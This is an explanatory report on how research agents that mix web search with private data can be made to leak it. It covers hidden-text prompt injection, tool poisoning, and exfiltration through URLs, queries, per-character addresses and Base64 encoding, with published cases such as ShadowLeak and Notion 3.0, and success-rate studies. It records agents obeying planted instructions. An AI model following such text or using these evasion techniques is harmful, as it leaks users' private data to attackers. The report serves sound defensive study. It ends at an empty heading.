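# Security risks of AI research agents that combine live web search with private data, and staged workflows as a mitigation

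## What is a research agent that uses both the web and private data, and why is the combination risky?

A research agent is a language model that answers a question over many steps. It decides what to search for, opens documents, searches again based on what it has read, and writes a report, usually with citations. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity offer such agents under the name "deep research". *Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen et al., 2026), a survey of the field, notes that a single run can read hundreds of web pages within minutes to tens of minutes.

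Many of these agents can also read private material, such as a mailbox, a shared drive or a company's customer records, which is often why businesses want them. Combining this access with web search is risky because anyone can publish on the web, and looking something up there sends information to an outside party. An agent that keeps searching after reading private records could leak them in its requests, either by accident or because it follows malicious instructions on a web page.

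### A run from question to report

OpenAI's developer guide *Deep research* gives the example of an agent that assesses sales leads by reading a customer record from an internal database and then searching the web for public background. A salesperson might ask it whether a company is worth a visit.

At the start, the model's context (all the text it receives as input when choosing its next step) contains the developer's instructions, the question and descriptions of the available tools. The model then writes a tool call, a structured request to outside software, in this case for one customer record. Ordinary software around the model carries out the call and adds the result to the context, including the contact's name and email address. The model then chooses its next call, perhaps a web search for the company's engineering team. The search returns titles, web addresses and short excerpts.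 When the model opens one of the pages, the page's text is added to the same context, so the model chooses its next step with both the page and the customer record as input.

Luo and colleagues report that this loop can repeat tens to hundreds of times in a deep research session. Each new query depends on what the model has already read, so a page found early can set the direction of everything after it. The session ends when the model writes its report.

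OpenAI wrote that guide for two older models and now recommends GPT-6.2 Astra for long research runs, but the loop is the same. The model decides whether to search and refines its searches as it reads, while the developer decides which tools it has. According to *Web search*, a page of documentation for OpenAI's agent service, leaving out the search tool disables built-in search, even if a user's prompt asks for a search.

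### Connectors, searches and pages

A connector is software that gives the agent access to a data source such as a mailbox or customer database. Many connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking AI applications to outside data and tools, which Anthropic's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* compares to a USB-C port. The program that provides the data or tools is called an MCP server. For its deep research models, OpenAI requires a server with one tool that takes a query and returns a list of results, and another that takes a result's identifier and returns the document. Developers can also upload files to a searchable store or paste private text into the prompt. Private text can enter the agent's context through any of these routes.

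Web access has the same two parts, which people often lump together as "web search". A search sends a query to a search provider and returns a list of results. Opening a page sends a request for a particular address and returns the page's text. OpenAI treats these as separate actions of one tool, while Anthropic offers page fetching as a separate tool. The difference matters here because the search provider sees the query, whereas a page request can reach the site's owner, who may be anybody.

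### Why a read-only tool still sends data out

Search and fetch tools are read-only, so they cannot delete files, send email or change anything else. OpenAI lets MCP tool calls in a deep research run go ahead without human approval, reasoning that reviewing read-only actions adds little.

The model writes every search query, and whoever runs the search receives it. Web addresses can also carry data out. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that opening a link sends the requested address to the site, and sites commonly log the addresses they receive. The part after the site's name can contain almost anything, such as a document title or an email address, and the site's owner can read it in the log. The user may not notice, because software also requests addresses in the background when it loads an image or previews a link. A site can keep this data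 even if the user has a privacy agreement with the model's vendor. Anthropic notes that its basic fetch tool is eligible for zero data retention, but that a website's publisher may keep any parameters in the address.

In the same guide that rules out approvals, OpenAI warns that a hostile MCP server could respond to a search with no results and a request to include customer data in the next query. This warning is in tension with ruling out approvals, because making a tool "read-only" restricts what it can do to the data source but doesn't limit what its queries can contain.

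Some of this outward flow is intentional. *How Deep Research Agents Can Leak Your Data*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, quotes product documentation that says ChatGPT can use information from connectors to inform its web searches. An agent without this ability would be much less useful. The salesperson wants background on the company in the record, and a search for that company more or less has to name it. The post also says that a run often lasts more than ten minutes with no human in the loop.

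### Prompt injection

Exfiltration is the transfer of private data to someone with no right to it. An outsider can attempt it through prompt injection, which means planting instructions in content the agent reads to make it do something its user did not ask for.

The term "prompt injection" is older than research agents. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, recalls coining it in 2022 by analogy with SQL injection, in which text from a web form runs as a database command. Discussion at first centred on users who attacked a model directly. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, described and named indirect prompt injection, the version that matters for research agents. The attacker leaves text where a model is likely to retrieve it, without touching the victim's system. In one demonstration, Microsoft's Bing Chat reacted to instructions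 hidden from the human reader on a web page.

The standard defence against SQL injection doesn't work against prompt injection, as David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. A database can receive the command and the data separately, so it never runs the data as a command. A language model receives both as one sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words) and predicts the next token. For example, when a recruiter's system asks a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden an instruction, the model receives that instruction in the same sequence as the recruiter's request, even though the developer thinks of it as data.

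Developers use special markers to label text as coming from the user, a tool or the model's own earlier reasoning, and they train the model to give tool output no authority. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether the model internally distinguishes text according to these markers. They wrapped identical text in different markers and trained a simple classifier to identify the marker from the model's internal activity alone. They then marked an entire conversation about gardening as user text. The classifier still identified the passages written in the style of the model's reasoning as the model's own reasoning, with an average score of 85%, against 2% for user text.

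That result comes from one conversation with one open model, gpt-oss-20b, though Ye and colleagues report the same pattern in others. Attempts to make an agent send out data also succeeded more often when the classifier found more confusion about the text's source. Across 1,000 attempts, the success rate rose from 2% where it found the least confusion to 70% where it found the most.

Better training might shrink this error. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, ask whether it could ever reach zero. Take some internal representation of a piece of text, and let the best possible detector guess whether it came from a trusted or an untrusted source. If both are equally common, the detector's error rate is

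error = ½ × (1 − TV)

Total variation distance (TV) measures how far apart the two groups of representations are, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The detector does no better than a coin toss at 0 and is wrong 1% of the time at 0.98. The error reaches zero only at 1, but common words such as "the" and "write" enter the model as the same vector whether they appear in an instruction or on a web page.

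This argument is conclusive only at the model's input. Deeper in the model, where the model has mixed each word with its position and surroundings, Pant and colleagues assume some overlap rather than derive it. The gardening experiment makes that assumption look reasonable. Their theorem rules out a perfect guarantee against attacks, but it leaves open how rare successful attacks could become. It also does not apply where a mechanism outside the model decides which tool calls go ahead.

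David C reaches a similar practical position without the mathematics. In security, a "confused deputy" is a program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf. David C argues that language models are inherently confusable, so developers should concentrate on limiting what a confused model can do.

### The lethal trifecta

Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for three capabilities that together allow an agent to be used for data theft: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content (any text or image that an outsider could have written or altered), and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can read a planted instruction, follow it to retrieve private data, and send that data to an outsider. Removing any one capability prevents this attack, because the attacker then has no data to steal, no way to instruct the agent, or no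 way to get the data out.

Web search supplies two of the three because it brings in text from strangers and sends out queries and web addresses. The table applies the same test to other common tools. In it, a "route out" is any action that sends data to an outsider.

| Tool | Private data | Untrusted content | Route out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | No | Yes | Yes, to the search provider |
| Opening a live web page | No | Yes | Yes, to the site's owner |
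| Read-only mailbox connector from a trusted operator | Yes | Yes, since anyone can send an email | No |
| Company's own server for customer records | Yes | Only if outsiders can fill in fields | No |
| MCP server run by a stranger | Depends on the server | Yes | Yes, to the server's operator |

A developer who adds web search to any private source therefore creates the risky combination, even though each of the two tools looks harmless on its own. Willison faults MCP for encouraging users to mix tools from different origins in this way. Anthropic gives a similar warning about its page-fetching tool, advising developers to use it only in trusted environments or with non-sensitive data.

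OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes the same danger in the source-and-sink terms of older security engineering. An attacker needs a source, which is a way to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. Untrusted content is the source. Sinks include sending information to a third party, following a link, and using a tool. Private data is not a separate item in this analysis, but it is what makes an outgoing message dangerous.

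The two accounts lead to different advice. Willison tells users who combine tools themselves to avoid the trifecta altogether. OpenAI sells products that contain it, and aims to limit the damage when manipulation succeeds. It compares an agent to a customer-service worker whom some callers will certainly deceive, so the employer caps the refunds the worker can give. Most attempts that OpenAI knows of to extract secrets from ChatGPT fail because the model refuses. The trifecta shows where theft is possible but does not measure how often it would succeed. For developers with sensitive data, OpenAI also suggests doing the web research first and the private-data work afterwards, without web access.

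### Three different harms

The trifecta describes data theft steered by an attacker, which requires all three conditions. Radware's *ShadowLeak* showed this in ChatGPT's deep research agent, which had access to Gmail and browsing. One crafted email made the agent leak inbox data without any action by the user.

An agent that has private data and a way to send information out can leak that data without anyone planting malicious instructions. Its web queries draw on what it has read, and someone who can see them can piece the facts together. *MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) found that an observer who saw only an agent's web queries could frequently infer private information about a company, even though single queries may look harmless. A perfect defence against prompt injection would not prevent this kind of leak.

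The remaining harm is that planted text can make the report wrong, which requires only that the agent read untrusted content. Greshake and colleagues listed manipulated summaries alongside data theft in 2023, but the planted text does not need to contain instructions. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) shows that a short text added to one frequently retrieved page, on a site such as Reddit or Wikipedia, can lead agents to cite it and promote whatever the attacker chose. Luo and colleagues tested an attack of this type on open-source research agents and found that a change of about 13 words reached the agent in 57% to 76% of runs and was cited in 38% to 51% of reports.

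Luo and colleagues planted pages that contained no instructions, only an invented criterion for comparing the options. Across 3,520 runs in a sealed test environment, these pages made the attacker's candidate the top pick in 16% to 28% of reports, while prompt injection on the same budget had almost no effect. A filter that looks for instructions would miss such pages. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) deliberately excludes planted instructions from its tests and still finds that misleading material can produce false conclusions.

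So even a model that perfectly separated instructions from data could be misled by false information. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that this applies to actions as well as reports, because false data can end up in the details of a tool call even when the agent has not followed an outsider's instructions. An agent confined to the public web is just as exposed to this harm, because a misleading page can cause it even if the agent has no private data and no way to send data out.

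## How can a web page or a tool result make the agent send out private data?

An attacker who wants to steal private data through a research agent needs four things to happen:

1. Planted text enters the agent's context.
2. The agent collects private data, if the data is not already in its context.
3. The agent packs the data into a request, such as a web address or a search query.
4. The request reaches the attacker.

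*Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025), a study of attacks on MCP tools, divides the same process into ingestion, collection and disclosure. Splitting disclosure further into packing and arrival is useful because an agent can follow the planted text exactly and still send the data to someone other than the attacker.

### From a web page to the attacker's log

*Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration* (Rall, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) tested a simple version of this attack. The agent could look up documents in a company's internal knowledge base and retrieve the text of a website. The knowledge base contained a secret about a fictional Project Alpha. The researchers copied part of Wikipedia's article on artificial intelligence into a blog post and added instructions in white text on a white background, which a human visitor would not see.

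A user then asked the agent to summarise the post. When the agent opened it, the hidden instructions entered the context along with the article. They directed the agent to look up the Project Alpha secret, insert it into a web address on the researchers' server and open that address. The server logged every address it received, so when the attack worked, the secret appeared in the log. The tools for looking up documents and opening pages both worked normally throughout.

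Rall and colleagues sent the agent straight to their page, but a real attacker would have to get the agent to find it. They suggest that an attacker could create a fake supplier directory that ranks well when a company's agent searches for gear suppliers. An attacker could also add text to a page that agents already find. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* examined the web addresses that three open-source research agents retrieved for 176 questions and found that 17% to 23% of the addresses were on platforms where users write the content. The attack in that paper aims to change the agent's report, but an attacker could presumably plant instructions to send out data in the same way.

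The attack requires no click, because a research agent only has to read the planted text. Luo and colleagues contrast this with attacks on agents that operate websites, where the text has to induce a click. The user is also unlikely to notice the text by checking the page. Luo and colleagues cite a large survey of real web pages by Nestaas and colleagues, in which most of the planted instructions were invisible to human readers.

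### The sales agent, call by call

OpenAI's developer guide applies the attack to its sales-lead agent. The attacker has a website that ranks highly for a relevant search, and one of its pages contains hidden instructions. The guide prints a simplified log of three tool calls:

| Call | What the agent sends | Who receives it | What enters the context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch a record | The record's identifier | The company's own MCP server | The contact's name, email address and other details |
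| Search the web | The company's name and "engineering team" | The search provider | Results that include text from the attacker's page |
| Search the web | The company's name, "valuation" and the entire customer record | The search provider | Further results |

The agent had already fetched the customer record for a legitimate reason when it came across the planted text, so the hidden instructions only had to ask for something that was already in the context. In Rall and colleagues' test, the instructions came first and sent the agent to find the data. The attack works in either order, as long as the planted text and the private data are in the same context before the agent sends out a request.

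The third call in the log is a search, so it sends the record first to the search provider, although OpenAI's commentary says it sends the record to the attacker's site. That site would receive the record directly only if the tool treated the query as an address and opened it, or if the agent made another call to open a page on the site with the record in the address. Another call is plausible because OpenAI's web tool can open pages, so the danger is real even though the log doesn't show the request that would complete the theft. OpenAI was still publishing the example in this form in August 2026.

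The attacker could also obtain the record by seeing the search queries. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Search* explains that ChatGPT rewrites a user's request into targeted queries and sends them to outside search providers without the user's account information or IP address. For business accounts, OpenAI's *ChatGPT search for Enterprise and Edu* names Bing as the recipient and describes a similar separation. This hides who is asking, but any customer name or email address in the query itself is still exposed.

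Outsiders seem to have seen such queries once, by accident. TechSpot reports that in September 2025 website owners began finding what looked like whole ChatGPT prompts in Google Search Console, a service that shows owners which searches led Google to list their pages. A bug had apparently put a ChatGPT address in front of each prompt and run the whole text as a Google search. Google split the address into words, and sites that ranked for those words could see the prompt. According to heise's *ChatGPT prompts apparently appeared in Google Search Console*, Jason Packer, the consultant who investigated, counted 200 such entries but was not fully certain where they came from. OpenAI said it had fixed an error that affected a small number of searches.

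An attacker who controls part of a query could in principle exploit a fault like this by making the agent add search terms that the attacker's site ranks for. This would be a much less reliable way to receive data than running the server that the agent contacts.

The planted text can also come from sources other than the web. *Data Exfiltration in OpenAI Agent Builder via MCP*, by the security company PromptArmor, describes a working attack on a similar sales system, in which the text arrived through an enquiry form. PromptArmor used OpenAI's low-code tool for building agents. One agent read the form submissions, a second read new contacts from the customer database Salesforce, and a third used this information to write and send emails. PromptArmor submitted a form posing as a business partner under a confidentiality agreement, and the third agent emailed the Salesforce contacts to the address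 given in the form.

Data could leave this system more easily than it could leave a read-only research agent, because this system could send email, but the way the text moved through it is relevant to both. In its written reasoning, the first agent identified the form's instructions as an attack and declined to follow them. It then passed the form on unchanged, reasoning that this was not the same as obeying it. A separate model that checked the material for planted instructions also let it through.

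### ShadowLeak: in by email, out by browser

ShadowLeak, an attack on ChatGPT's deep research agent that Radware reported to OpenAI in June 2025, delivers its instructions by email. The attacker sends a message to the victim's Gmail account that looks like a follow-up to a company restructuring, and can hide the instructions in tiny or white text. The instructions take effect only after the user makes an ordinary request. In Radware's test, the user asked for deep research on that day's emails to gather information about a process for new employees.

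The agent then read the inbox, which contained the attacker's email and a genuine one from human resources with an employee's name and address. The planted text asked the agent to extract those details, add them to the URL of a page it described as a public employee lookup, and open that page. The page was on a server the attacker controlled. The user's screen showed no sign of the request.

In Radware's first attempts, the agent refused to send personal details to an outside address, whether the email plainly instructed it to or presented this as the user's own wish. It flagged the address as suspicious and searched the web for it instead of opening it. The researchers then asked the agent about its tools and learned that browser.open could request a page directly. Naming that tool in the email sometimes worked. It worked more often when the email blamed failures on the network and asked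 the agent to retry, but some requests arrived without the personal details.

The last change was to have the agent convert the details to Base64, a standard encoding that represents data as letters and digits and that anybody can reverse. The email presented this as a security measure. According to Radware, the model encoded the details before the request reached the software that carries it out, so any check at that level would have found only a harmless-looking string. Radware inferred this from outside OpenAI's systems, though it fits the pattern of failures.

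The finished email used methods familiar from fraud against people. It claimed that the agent had full authorisation, said the data was public, warned that the report would be deficient without the lookup and gave a worked example. OpenAI's 2026 post on resisting prompt injection notes that the most effective attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, which means manipulating people into breaking security rules.

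OpenAI illustrates that point with an email whose wording matches the one Radware published, and reports that it worked 50% of the time. Radware reports a 100% success rate in repeated tests. Neither company says how many attempts it made. They may have tested different versions of the email, since Radware sent OpenAI a more reliable variant the day after its first report and published only one of several that worked. The agent's restrictions also varied from run to run. Even a 50% success rate would suit an attacker, who can easily send another email.

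In ShadowLeak, the request containing the private data went out from OpenAI's servers, where the agent's browser runs. Earlier attacks such as EchoLeak, which Aim Security found, relied on the user's device to load an image with the private data in its address. An organization can monitor traffic from its own devices, and the assistant's maker can restrict which sites images may come from. In ShadowLeak, the organization's monitoring could not detect the request, and Radware found no comparable restriction on the addresses the agent could open.

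That finding contradicts OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), published at launch in February. The card states that OpenAI did not allow the agent to construct or visit arbitrary addresses, so that it could not put a secret into one. It also reports tests in which planted instructions almost never succeeded after safety training. All five types of attack in those tests were designed to change the agent's final answer, for example to make it recommend a website. None was designed to make it send out data, so the results had little bearing on whether ShadowLeak would work.

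OpenAI had fixed the flaw by early August 2025 and marked it as resolved on September 3. In The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent*, OpenAI confirmed receiving the report, and Radware said it had not seen anyone exploit the flaw.

### Leaking data without editing an address

The fix targeted the third step. According to Radware's *ZombieAgent*, a follow-up to ShadowLeak, ChatGPT would now open an address only exactly as it had received it, with nothing added. In September 2025 Radware reported a way around this. The attacker's email supplied a list of ready-made addresses, one for each letter and digit and one for a space. The planted text told ChatGPT to find the sensitive data and spell it out by opening the matching addresses one after another.

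The attacker could then read the data from the server's log. For a name that starts with Z, the agent requests the address for Z, then the address for the second letter, and so on. Because requests can arrive out of order, Radware prepared a separate set of addresses for each position in the string. Ten positions need 260 addresses for letters and 100 for digits.

ChatGPT leaks private data through its choice of which addresses to open, even though no single address contains the data and ChatGPT never alters one. Each choice among 37 addresses can convey at most log₂ 37, or about 5.2 bits. This is slower than sending a whole record in one request, but several requests can easily convey a password. A rule against editing addresses therefore limits how fast data can leak but doesn't stop it. OpenAI fixed this flaw on December 16, 2025, and has since described a broader check on outgoing requests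 called Safe Url.

Radware also found a way to plant instructions in one conversation that ChatGPT would follow in later ones, using its memory feature. If a user shared a file with planted instructions, ChatGPT could save two rules in its memory. One was to read a particular email from the attacker before answering any message and follow the instructions in it, and the other was to store any sensitive information the user mentioned. The user had to share the file only once. OpenAI had barred ChatGPT from using memory in a chat where it had already used a connector, but ChatGPT could still read its memory first and use the connector afterwards.

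### A search tool that opens full addresses

Whether a tool runs a search or requests a page depends on the input it accepts, which may not be clear from its name. Notion, an application for documents and databases, introduced agents in version 3.0 in September 2025. Within days, the security company CodeIntegrity showed that the agents' web search tool could send out a client list.

Willison, in *The Hidden Risk in Notion 3.0 AI Agents*, credits the attack to Abi Raghuram. A PDF contained hidden instructions in white text on a white background. They told the agent to read a list of clients stored in Notion and combine all the clients' names, companies and annual recurring revenue (the yearly value of a customer's subscription) into one string. The agent was then to add the string to a web address, which the text presented as an internal company system, and pass the address to the search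 tool.

Notion's tool accepted search terms but also fetched full web addresses, so the client list went straight to the server named in the PDF. A tool that accepted only search terms would have sent the string to a search provider instead. Rall and colleagues likewise call the page-fetching function in their test a web search tool. With some tools, then, an attack doesn't need the request that was missing from OpenAI's sales example, because the "search" is itself a visit to the attacker's site.

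The Decoder's *Notion AI agents get security update after potential data leak* (2025) adds that the PDF looked like a customer feedback report and that its hidden text imitated an internal work instruction. The attack began when a user uploaded the file and asked for a summary. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4, then one of the leading models, whose safety training did not prevent the leak.

Notion responded by improving its detection of planted instructions, including those in attached files. It also began requiring the user's approval before an agent opens a suspicious or model-generated link, and let administrators turn off web access. According to Notion's current help page, administrators can also restrict which addresses agents may reach, but no system protects perfectly against every attack. The approval step and address restrictions address this attack more directly than better detection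 does, because they apply even if the agent follows the planted instructions.

### Connected tools as the way in and the way out

Turning off web access blocks only one way for private data to leak. Security researcher Johann Rehberger, who writes the blog Embrace The Red, showed that ChatGPT's deep research agent could also send data from one connector to another.

Rehberger connected ChatGPT to Linear, an application that software teams use to track tasks as "tickets", and to a home-made MCP server called Remote Matrix. The server offered only the search and fetch tools that OpenAI required, and it logged everything it received. Rehberger planted instructions in some of the tickets and in the description of the server's own tool, and asked ChatGPT for a table of all open tickets. The instructions in the description made ChatGPT write its queries in the voice of a caveman, which was a harmless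 way to show that they had worked.

The log also contained sensitive information from Linear. ChatGPT had taken details of a live service and its login credentials from several tickets and combined them in a single query to Remote Matrix. Anyone who controlled that server would have received them without needing a web page, an email or a search engine.

It is hard to tell how much of this leak the planted text caused, because the post does not report a comparison without it. Rehberger planted the instructions to make a leak more likely, but had also selected both sources, and the agent had asked whether it should search both. An agent that looks for related material in a second source will reuse words from the first. An accident in the same test gives clearer evidence that tickets can steer the agent. One ticket still contained instructions from an old experiment with Devin, a different AI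 agent, and ChatGPT appeared to start looking for a way to post a message on Slack, though nobody had asked it to.

An attack takes fewer steps when the operator of a connected server is hostile, because the same server can deliver the planted text and collect the data. In OpenAI's example, a server answers a search with a request for customer data. The customer's record is already in the agent's context, and the agent's next query sends it to the operator. Outside deep research, OpenAI's MCP tool requires approval before every call by default, because a server may request data that the user would not want to share with its operator.

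A hostile server can influence the agent before answering any query. A model chooses between tools by reading each one's name, description and list of input fields, all of which the server's operator writes. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) describes two ways to abuse them. One is to request more information than the tool needs. For example, a company-lookup tool might have a field for the customer's email address, and the model may fill it in. Such a field contains no obvious instruction to disobey the user, so it would be hard to tell from a badly designed form.

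The other way is to redirect the agent's work. In the paper's example, a tool's name and description present it as a security check that must run after every other tool and receive their output. A model that follows this description sends the tool whatever the others return, regardless of what the user asked for. Connecting such a tool to the sales agent would expose every customer record the agent read, even if the tool that supplied the records was trustworthy.

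*MCPTox* (2025), a set of tests for this kind of attack, calls it "tool poisoning", a term from the company Invariant Labs. It distinguishes poisoned tool descriptions from instructions in a tool's results, such as a malicious user review that the tool retrieves. Results enter the agent's context only after a call, but descriptions are already there when the agent makes its first choice, so a check that examines only results would miss a poisoned description. Notion similarly warns its customers that tool names and descriptions from outside servers enter the agent's context and could contain instructions.

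### The cases compared

Two of the cases in the table are OpenAI's hypothetical examples. Researchers carried out the others.

| Case | Where the text entered | Data taken | How the data left | What the user did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sales agent (hypothetical) | Web page | Customer record | Search query; a page request would complete the theft | Asked for research on a sales lead |
| Rall and colleagues | Web page | Project secret | Web address | Asked for a summary of the page |
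| PromptArmor's sales system | Enquiry form | Salesforce contacts | Email | Ran the system |
| ShadowLeak (Radware) | Email | Employee's name and address | Web address, opened from OpenAI's servers | Asked for research on the day's emails |
| ZombieAgent (Radware) | Email | Personal data from the inbox | A series of ready-made web addresses | Asked for a task involving Gmail |
| Notion 3.0 (CodeIntegrity) | PDF | Client names, companies and revenue | Web address passed to the search tool | Uploaded the PDF and asked for a summary |
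| Rehberger's test | Tickets and a tool description | Service details and credentials | Query to another connected server | Connected both sources and asked for a list of issues |
| OpenAI's hostile server (hypothetical) | Search reply from the server | Customer information | Next query to the same server | Connected the server |

None of these attacks required the user to click a malicious link. For ShadowLeak, the attacker only needed the victim's address to send an email, and the victim only had to use the agent as intended. The Notion attack required somebody to upload the attacker's file, and an attack through a hostile server requires somebody to connect that server. Advice to be careful with unfamiliar files and servers could prevent the last two attacks but would do little against ShadowLeak.

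The planted text came from a web page only in OpenAI's hypothetical example and in Rall and colleagues' laboratory test. In the attacks on ChatGPT and Notion, it came from email, a file, tickets or a tool description. A private source can therefore supply the planted text as well as the data, so an agent that never reads the public web may still receive an attacker's instructions. Web pages may still be a serious danger, because security researchers choose attacks they can demonstrate, and an email to a known inbox is easier to arrange than a page that ranks for the right search.

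In every attack that researchers carried out, the data went directly to a web server, mailbox or connected MCP server that the recipient controlled. None of the attacks depended on recovering a query from a search provider. The risk of this kind of theft is therefore better demonstrated for tools that open addresses than for tools that can only send search terms to a fixed provider.

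## How likely is such an attack to succeed, and are attackers trying it?

The attacks in the previous section show that attackers can steal data through a research agent. A company that wants to connect its customer records to one also needs to know how often such attacks would work. Published success rates range from 0% to 100%, partly because of differences in models and test methods. Some testers try a fixed attack text once, while others keep rewriting it until it works.

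Most tests also cover only part of the attack. Testers usually give the model the planted text instead of leaving the agent to find it, so their success rates measure how often an attack works once the planted text has reached the agent.

### The same attack on many models

Rall and colleagues tested more than two dozen models with their attack, in which hidden text on a web page instructs the agent to fetch a project secret. They ran 1,068 attacks on each model, using 89 templates in their original form and in 11 altered forms, such as a Hindi translation, a Base64 encoding and a version with emoji in place of key words. The table gives some of the results.

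| Model | Parameters (billions) | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | Not public | 72.4% |
| Qwen3 235B | 235 | 28.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 109 | 14.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 402 | 10.1% |
| Hermes 4 70B | 70.6 | 6.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 685 | 1.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B | 8 | 0.3% |
| Hermes 4 405B | 406 | 0.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Not public | 0.0% |

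Rall and colleagues found no clear link between a model's size and its resistance. They attribute the differences to training, noting that OpenAI trains its models on examples in which a tool's output conflicts with higher-ranking instructions. That would explain why OpenAI's models all did well. But the experiment did not vary the training, and models from the same company could differ widely. Grok 3 Mini, for example, leaked the secret in only 4.5% of attacks, far less often than Grok 4.

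Disguising the text usually made the attack less effective. The original templates succeeded in a little over 12% of attempts across all models, and heavier alterations did worse. No model could decode instructions written in binary. The test had no filter, though, and an attacker might still disguise text to get past one.

Several of the most effective templates came from a public competition and had been available since 2023. The best of them worked without modification on about 30% of the models, so developers had not trained all their models against even well-known attacks.

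Rall and colleagues sent the agent straight to the malicious page, with no defence besides the model's own training, which made the attack more likely to succeed than it would be in practice. But they also made success less likely by trying each text only once, when an attacker could adjust it after a failure and try again.

A score of 0.0% here means that none of the 1,068 attacks worked, since a single success would have rounded to 0.1%. A model with this score can still be vulnerable to other attacks. The Notion agent that sent out a client list in September 2025 ran on Claude Sonnet 4, which scored 0.0%, but the attack used a different text, written for Notion.

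### What rewording can do to a score of 0%

*The Framing Gap* (Rahman and Kim, 2026) measured how much the wording matters. The agent had a secret token in its context and a policy that allowed it to send the token to only one trusted site. The user asked for a summary of a web page, and the agent chose a single action, either finishing with a reply or sending data to an address. The tools only recorded what the agent tried to do, so no data was actually sent. An attack counted as a success only if the agent kept the token secret when it read a clean version of the page and tried to leak it when it read the altered version.

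The researchers began with ten familiar types of attack, including direct commands, hidden text, fake policy notices and encoded instructions. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model from 2024, leaked nothing in 200 trials. They then kept the same goal but presented the secret token as a routine part of the request, for example as a checksum or a configuration value. GPT-4o leaked the token in all 20 trials with each of these two wordings. Other wordings were less effective, and the average leak rate across all eight was 40%.

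Those 100% figures, like the 0% they replaced, can change with the wording of the attack. Rahman and Kim wrote five paraphrases of the checksum attack and found success rates from 0% to 100%, with an average of 52%. The average for the configuration attack was 14%. Reporting the success rate of one text as the rate for a type of attack can therefore be misleading.

An attacker can exploit this variation by trying several texts. An attacker who picks one of the five checksum paraphrases at random has a 52% chance of success. The chance rises to 82% with two paraphrases and 96% with three. These figures assume that the attacker already has a working idea and can write paraphrases about as good as the researchers'.

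Rahman and Kim found it much harder to invent a working pretext than to adapt one. They wrote 13 web pages around new pretexts for including the token, and none worked in 130 trials. When they took a page that worked and changed only the name of the field and its short justification, some versions succeeded up to 60% of the time. A working page is therefore valuable to other attackers, who can adapt it without understanding why it works.

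The model's confidentiality policy made little difference. The reworded attacks succeeded in 31.9% of trials with the policy and 38.1% without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The attack never succeeded when the planted page described the token as a credential. GPT-4o seems to have reacted more to suspicious wording on the page than to its confidentiality policy.

With no leaks in 200 trials of a fixed set of ten attack texts, the statistical upper limit on the true leak rate is 1.9%, but only for those texts. More trials with the same texts would lower that limit but would not test the checksum wording.

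GPT-4o is an old model, and the agent had only one step in which to act. Five of the six models in the study became much more vulnerable when the wording changed, but all six were old or small. The ChatGPT product also resisted where GPT-4o on its own did not, leaking the secret in none of 48 valid trials. That test counted only leaks in ChatGPT's reply and used no connectors, so it is weak evidence about an agent that can send data out through a web address. It also could not show which part of the product stopped the attacks.

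### Tests in which the attacker adapts

AgentDojo, released in 2024 by researchers at ETH Zurich and Invariant Labs, is a widely used benchmark for this kind of attack. It gives an agent 97 ordinary tasks in simulated workplace, Slack, banking and travel applications, and plants an attacker's instructions in the data that the tools return. Software then checks the state of the applications to see whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's. Both checks are necessary because an agent that did nothing would resist every attack.

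Researchers can add their own attacks to AgentDojo, but its standard attacks use fixed text, so a score on them doesn't measure how well a defence resists adaptive attacks. In an adaptive attack, the attacker changes the text in response to the defence, perhaps by rewriting it after each failure or by designing it around a known weakness.

A single well-chosen change to an attack can make it succeed far more often. In the study of role confusion described earlier, Ye and colleagues asked agents with access to a file of secrets to summarise a web page. When the page contained an ordinary fake command to upload the file, most models obeyed in 0% to 2% of 100 attacks. Adding forged text in the style of the model's own reasoning raised the rate to between 56% and 70% on every model, even though the researchers didn't revise the text after failures. The six models in the study include gpt-oss-120b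 and GPT-5 nano, which both scored 0.0% in the tests by Rall and colleagues.

The style of the forged text mattered more than its argument. In a related test on harmful chat requests, absurd justifications worked about as well as plausible ones. When the researchers kept the argument but removed the characteristic phrasing, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. Learning to recognise common attacks would give a model little protection against text that resembles its own reasoning.

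*The Attacker Moves Second*, a 2025 paper by Nasr and colleagues, is the best-known work on adaptive attacks. Ye and colleagues cite it among the evidence that human testers and adaptive attacks routinely approach 100% success against models with near-perfect benchmark scores. Such tests usually give the attacker many tries and good feedback, which a real attacker may not have, but they show that many models' defences mostly fail against a determined attacker.

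Training a model specifically against injection can have the same problem. SecAlign trains a model to ignore instructions in a channel reserved for untrusted data. Rahman and Kim confirmed that it worked on a standard injection, which the untrained model obeyed in all 20 trials and the trained model in none. But against their reworded attacks, the trained model leaked the secret 32.5% of the time, compared with 21.2% for a model without the defence. The difference is within the noise they saw between runs, so it does not show that SecAlign made leaks more likely, but there is no sign that it helped. It may not have helped because its training did not cover agents that use tools.

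### How well current models resist

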